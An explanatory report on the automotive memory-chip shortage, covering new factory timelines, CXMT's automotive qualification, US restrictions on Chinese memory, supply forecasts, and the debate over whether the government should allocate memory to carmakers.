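Supply contracts and stockpiles mostly determine which buyers get the memory that factories already make. Chipmakers are also adding capacity, but carmakers get chips from a new factory later than most customers because automotive chips need extra testing. Carmakers can expect some additional supply in 2027 from a Micron factory in Virginia and from CXMT in China, but a factory approved now may not supply them before 2029.

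### From a factory decision to a finished car

A memory factory typically takes 18 months to two years from the first investment until most of its chips work, according to Yicai Global. Car memory has to go through two more steps after that:

1. The company finds a site and arranges permits, electricity and water.
2. Builders put up the cleanroom, and engineers install the equipment.
3. Engineers process wafers and adjust the equipment until enough of the chips work.
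4. The memory maker tests chips from several production lots to the automotive standard, including the six-week endurance test.
5. A direct supplier tests the chips in its own unit, and the carmaker approves the part.

The estimate of 18 months to two years probably assumes the first step is nearly finished. Chey Tae-won, who chairs SK Hynix's parent company, said factories take several years to build, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trade groups warn US gov't of strain in chip supply*.

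The later steps take about seven months at Micron's factory in Virginia, from the first DRAM made with its newer process to qualified output. That is fast, because the factory already existed and Micron had used the process elsewhere.

If a memory maker already has a site and permits and starts spending in January 2027, its factory would be working well between July 2028 and January 2029. If automotive testing then takes seven months and approval by suppliers and carmakers takes six more, the chips would reach cars between August 2029 and February 2030. The company could save a few months by starting the tests while it is still improving the manufacturing process.

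Memory makers often have little reason to start automotive testing early at a new factory. Engineers there change the process frequently to get more working chips from each wafer, and a significant change means repeating many of the tests. Server memory needs less of this testing and brings in money sooner. AI companies have also reserved much of the future output through long-term contracts. In June, Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron had redirected 70 to 80 percent of their advanced capacity to AI products.

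A factory that makes only server memory can still help carmakers if it takes over server orders from an older factory whose chips already have automotive approval. The older factory could then make more memory for cars, but its owner may prefer to sell more server memory from both factories.

### Which expansions matter for cars

The table lists expansions that could affect carmakers, and two American projects that may sound more helpful than they are.

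| Maker and site | What it will make | Status | Automotive memory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micron, Manassas, Virginia | DDR4 and LPDDR4 | Qualified output expected by the end of 2026 | Yes |
| Micron, Taoyuan, Taiwan | Memory | Construction halted as of November 5, 2026 | Unclear |
| Micron, Idaho and New York | DRAM | Most new capacity still years away | Unclear |
| CXMT, Shanghai | DRAM for servers, computers and other electronics | Equipment due in late 2026, mass production in 2027 | Yes, among other products |
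| YMTC, Wuhan | About half DRAM | Planned | Unclear |
| Samsung, Texas | Processors | Under construction | No |
| SK Hynix, Indiana | Packaging for chips made elsewhere | Planned | No new wafers |

Manassas is the most useful of these to carmakers outside China, because many existing car models need the older memory that Micron will make there. It will help little with cars that use LPDDR5.

Construction at Micron's $4.5 billion Taoyuan site, Fab 11E, halted after the company and the local union failed to agree on how employees should share in its profits. All work except minor safety tasks had practically stopped, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron's $4.5 billion Taoyuan plant construction halted amidst labor dispute*. Micron's existing factories in Taiwan were operating normally, so the dispute had not reduced current supply. If the dispute lasts, there will be less new memory later,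 and carmakers will face more competition for the available supply even if Taoyuan was never going to make their chips.

In June, SK Hynix planned to double its memory capacity in five years, according to a Wallstreetcn headline. That is about 15 percent a year. New manufacturing processes will also yield more memory per wafer, so the company's output can grow faster than that.

### CXMT's chips are already in Chinese cars

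CXMT, the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, has progressed in automotive memory faster than analysts expected. In February, when none of its DRAM was qualified to AEC-Q100, S&P Global (2026) thought the company was unlikely to contribute much to the car market before 2028. By June, according to Internet Info Agency, several of its DDR4, DDR5 and LPDDR5 products had qualified, and it was supplying BYD and Nio "at scale." No quantities are public, but Nio's founder, William Li, has also said that Nio validated CXMT's LPDDR5X in its cars.

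In November CXMT exhibited an automotive LPDDR5X chip with AEC-Q100 Grade 2 certification and the ASIL-D safety grade, according to 每经网's *国产存储切入车规赛道* (2026), a sponsored article on a Chinese business news site. One version has 315 solder balls, like the common automotive package for LPDDR5, so a supplier that already uses that package could probably switch to CXMT without a completely new circuit board. The supplier would still have to test the chip and get the carmaker's approval. CXMT's president, Cao Kanyu, said on November 17 that the company was also adapting LPDDR6 for cars, according to 东方财富网's *长鑫科技：正加快LPDDR6在车载场景的应用创新与拓展* (2026).

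Chinese carmakers will get these chips first. In November, 每经网's *国产车规级存储迎来规模上车窗口期* (2026) reported that they were speeding up their approval of domestic memory because of high prices and longer delivery times. Nio, Chery and Xiaomi each paid 158 million yuan for shares when CXMT went public in July. *在股王长鑫背后，小米和蔚来要开打算力战？* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, interpreted the purchase as a way to get memory ahead of other buyers. The prospectus favored investors that could help secure key supplies, but each stake was worth less than 0.03 percent of CXMT at its opening price, which is too small to give a carmaker any control over who gets the chips.

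Carmakers also have to compete with much larger customers in China. S&P Global expected phone and electronics makers, and possibly data centers, to take most of CXMT's additional output at first. Apple was negotiating in the summer to buy memory from CXMT and YMTC for devices it sells in China, according to *Apple seeks to buy Chinese-made memory chips with lobbying push* (2026). CXMT expects automotive memory to remain in short supply in 2027.

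Buying from CXMT does not save carmakers money either, since it reportedly charges the same prices as its rivals.

Carmakers elsewhere could still benefit. When BYD buys a CXMT chip instead of a Samsung one, Samsung has an automotive-grade chip left to sell to another carmaker. The effect is less direct when a Chinese phone maker switches, because the chips it no longer needs are not automotive-grade, and the memory maker can use the wafers for server chips instead. The freed supply could still be large. China accounted for about 30 percent of SK Hynix's revenue in 2024. If CXMT won a tenth of those sales, SK Hynix would have about 3 percent of its output to sell to others, similar to the car industry's share of memory purchases worldwide.

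YMTC is likely to matter less to carmakers in the next few years. It mainly makes NAND flash, and its role in cars is not as well documented as CXMT's. Its flash could reach carmakers through companies that buy memory chips, add a controller and sell the packaged product. In June, one such company, Longsys, introduced an automotive UFS product for cockpits that stores up to 2 terabytes. S&P Global expects about half of the output of YMTC's new Wuhan factory to be DRAM, but YMTC has little experience with DRAM and would still have to get it approved for cars.

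### What US rules restrict

American companies can buy memory from CXMT and YMTC. The Pentagon lists both as linked to China's military, but Apple needed no formal approval to buy from them. The main risk for a carmaker is political. S&P Global found that carmakers and suppliers were considering Chinese DRAM mainly for vehicles they sell outside the United States.

The Pentagon added CXMT to its list of Chinese military companies in January 2025. A version without CXMT and YMTC appeared briefly in February 2026 before the government withdrew it. The Pentagon kept CXMT on the list after a review in June, and the company is suing to be removed, according to Evertiq's *CXMT sues Pentagon over ‘Chinese military company’ designation* (2026).

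Federal agencies face a stricter rule for their own purchases. From December 23, 2027, they could no longer buy products with chips traceable to CXMT, YMTC or the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, with limited exceptions, according to Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). They could keep using and repairing equipment acquired before then, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026). If the final rule covers vehicle electronics, a carmaker that sells to federal fleets will have to track which of its cars contain Chinese memory or keep it out of every car of that model.

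Two House members want to go further. On July 16, Republican John Moolenaar and Democrat George Whitesides asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to oppose purchases from both companies. Their letter, *Moolenaar, Whitesides to Secretary Lutnick* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), refers to a "ban" in its title, although no general ban exists. They proposed a ban covering AI systems, data centers, federal computers and critical infrastructure, but did not mention cars.

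The two lawmakers also asked the government to consider adding CXMT to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies can sell to listed foreign firms and already includes YMTC. Listing CXMT could delay its new factory in Shanghai if the company needs American equipment. The lawmakers argued that cheap, subsidized Chinese memory would destroy Western manufacturers' profits. There is little sign of that in automotive memory yet, but it could happen once the shortage ends.

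### Why the forecasts differ

Yicai Global reports that CITIC Securities, a Chinese broker, expects the shortage to last until at least 2027, with little relief before new capacity opens in 2028. Micron has warned that demand will exceed supply through 2028. S&P Global expects conditions to improve toward the end of the decade, and Chey has said the shortage could last until 2030.

CITIC's forecast covers the memory market in general, while S&P's covers cars, which have to wait for extra testing and often need older chips. The two can both be right if a new factory opens in 2028 and its car chips take another year. Micron and SK Hynix also benefit when customers believe the shortage will last, because worried customers are more willing to sign long contracts.

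When memory supply catches up with demand depends mostly on how fast demand grows. Suppose that at the end of 2026 buyers want 20 percent more memory than the industry can make, and that output then grows 20 percent a year. Supply would catch up in early 2029 if demand grew 10 percent a year, and in early 2031 if it grew 15 percent. If demand also grew 20 percent a year, supply would never catch up. In this example, raising demand growth from 10 to 15 percent adds about two years to the shortage, so it matters more than whether one factory opens six months late.

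Memory supply is not expected to grow unusually fast. *Demand-Driven Memory Chip Shortage and Recommended Federal Actions* (2026), a letter from the chip industry trade association SEMI, puts growth in memory output at 19 percent a year. SEMI projects that spending on equipment for the main type of memory factory will rise 29 percent in 2026, to $52 billion, but only another 11 percent in 2027.

Cars' need for memory may grow faster than total DRAM output. The sponsored article about CXMT cites an estimate that smart cars worldwide will need 3.5 times as much DRAM in 2030 as in 2025, an increase of nearly 29 percent a year. If total output grows 19 percent a year, these cars' share of it would have to rise by about half over the five years to meet that need. The estimate comes from promotional material and may be too high, since carmakers can install less memory if it stays expensive. Even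 so, a modest increase in world output might not be enough for carmakers.

### What a fall in AI spending would do

All of these forecasts assume that AI companies keep buying memory. If those companies cut back sharply, carmakers could get more without waiting for new factories.

TrendForce expected HBM to take 22 percent of DRAM wafers at the end of 2026. If AI companies bought a quarter less HBM, memory makers could use 5.5 percent of their DRAM wafers for something else, which is probably more than they use for all the world's cars. Spot prices would likely fall first. Prices for car memory would follow as contracts came up for renewal, because memory makers could no longer earn as much from server memory. Carmakers that had agreed to minimum prices would benefit less.

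LPDDR5 would become easier to get within months, since memory makers already produce it in automotive grade. Older memory might not, because a company that has converted its LPDDR4 lines to newer products would have little reason to convert them back for a small group of customers. A company that still had LPDDR4 lines could keep them running longer.

The relief might also be temporary. Memory makers cut investment after the last bust, in 2023, and in another they would probably postpone some of the factories planned for 2028 and later. Carmakers could then face another shortage when demand recovered. A cut in AI spending large enough to end the shortage could also damage the wider economy and reduce car sales.

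### The June letter and the response

On June 3, 2026, nine trade groups asked the Treasury and Commerce departments to help. They included the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, two retail associations, two medical-device associations and several telecommunications groups. They wanted the government to:

- support faster expansion of memory production in the United States and allied countries;
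- use trade and investment agreements to secure supply;
- make sure that memory capacity "adequately serves all segments of the market";
- consider using the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chip production, for these purposes;
- make it easier to switch suppliers or redesign products;
- remove regulations that hold back new capacity;
- monitor supply and demand.

The third request comes closest to government allocation, but NCTA's *Industry Coalition Letter re Memory Shortage* (2026) does not propose quotas or price limits. Making redesigns easier would probably help medical-device companies more than carmakers, because a regulator has to approve many medical devices, while carmakers approve their own parts.

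The two departments and the Semiconductor Industry Association did not immediately comment, according to Claims Journal's *Automakers, Retailers Warn US Memory-Chip Shortage Is Impacting Prices* (2026). Wallstreetcn reported that Lutnick was already pressing Samsung and SK Hynix to build factories in the United States. Micron is the only company that makes memory wafers there. Even if Samsung and SK Hynix agreed, their factories would probably open too late to ease the 2027 shortage.

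SEMI, a chip industry association, answered on July 1 in a letter to Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the secretaries of state and war. All three big memory makers belong to SEMI, Morales (2026) reported in *SK hynix, Samsung, Micron among semiconductor industry group lobbying against government intervention*. SEMI warned against measures that "distort pricing or capacity decisions" and said long-term agreements and new factories were already addressing the problem. It asked for looser permitting rules, an extension of the tax credit for chip factories beyond 2026, and temporary tax relief for buyers of some electronics.

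The tax credit for factories could add supply, though only after several years. Relief for electronics buyers would worsen the shortage for carmakers, because it would help people buy more products that use the same scarce memory.

By the end of July, the public response had done little to make memory easier for carmakers to get. GM and Ford did more for their own supply that month by signing contracts with Micron.

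### Should the government decide who gets memory?

The best argument for intervention is that a small amount of memory can keep many people at work. If 10,000 cars need 8 gigabytes each and a wafer yields 4,000 gigabytes, the carmaker needs only 20 wafers. At $36,000 each, the wafers would bring the memory maker $720,000, while the cars, at $40,000 each, would be worth $400 million. A stoppage would also hurt workers and suppliers who had no part in the purchasing decision. Taxpayers have some claim as well, since the government has committed billions of dollars to memory production, including at Micron. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, had already urged Lutnick in the spring to work with domestic memory makers to protect the car industry's supply.

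But carmakers usually don't need the government's help, because a company with $400 million of cars at stake can outbid a data center for 20 wafers. Most have kept their factories running by paying more, so a quota would mainly save them money. It could also encourage them to ask for more memory than they need, and officials would have to compare their requests with those of hospitals, telephone companies and the military.

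SEMI's concern about investment is reasonable if companies expect the government to take their most profitable capacity whenever prices are high, but it applies much less to a small emergency reserve. Memory makers already run their factories at full capacity, so setting aside a fraction of a percent for cars would hardly change what they earn or build.

An American quota would also apply mainly to Micron's factories in the United States, because Washington has less power over factories in South Korea. Yet Micron has done more than its rivals to keep making older car memory. The case for intervention is therefore strongest when a carmaker needs a specific approved chip that a factory in the United States could make but no one will sell at a reasonable price. The government could then move that one order ahead of others without setting prices or dividing up the whole market.
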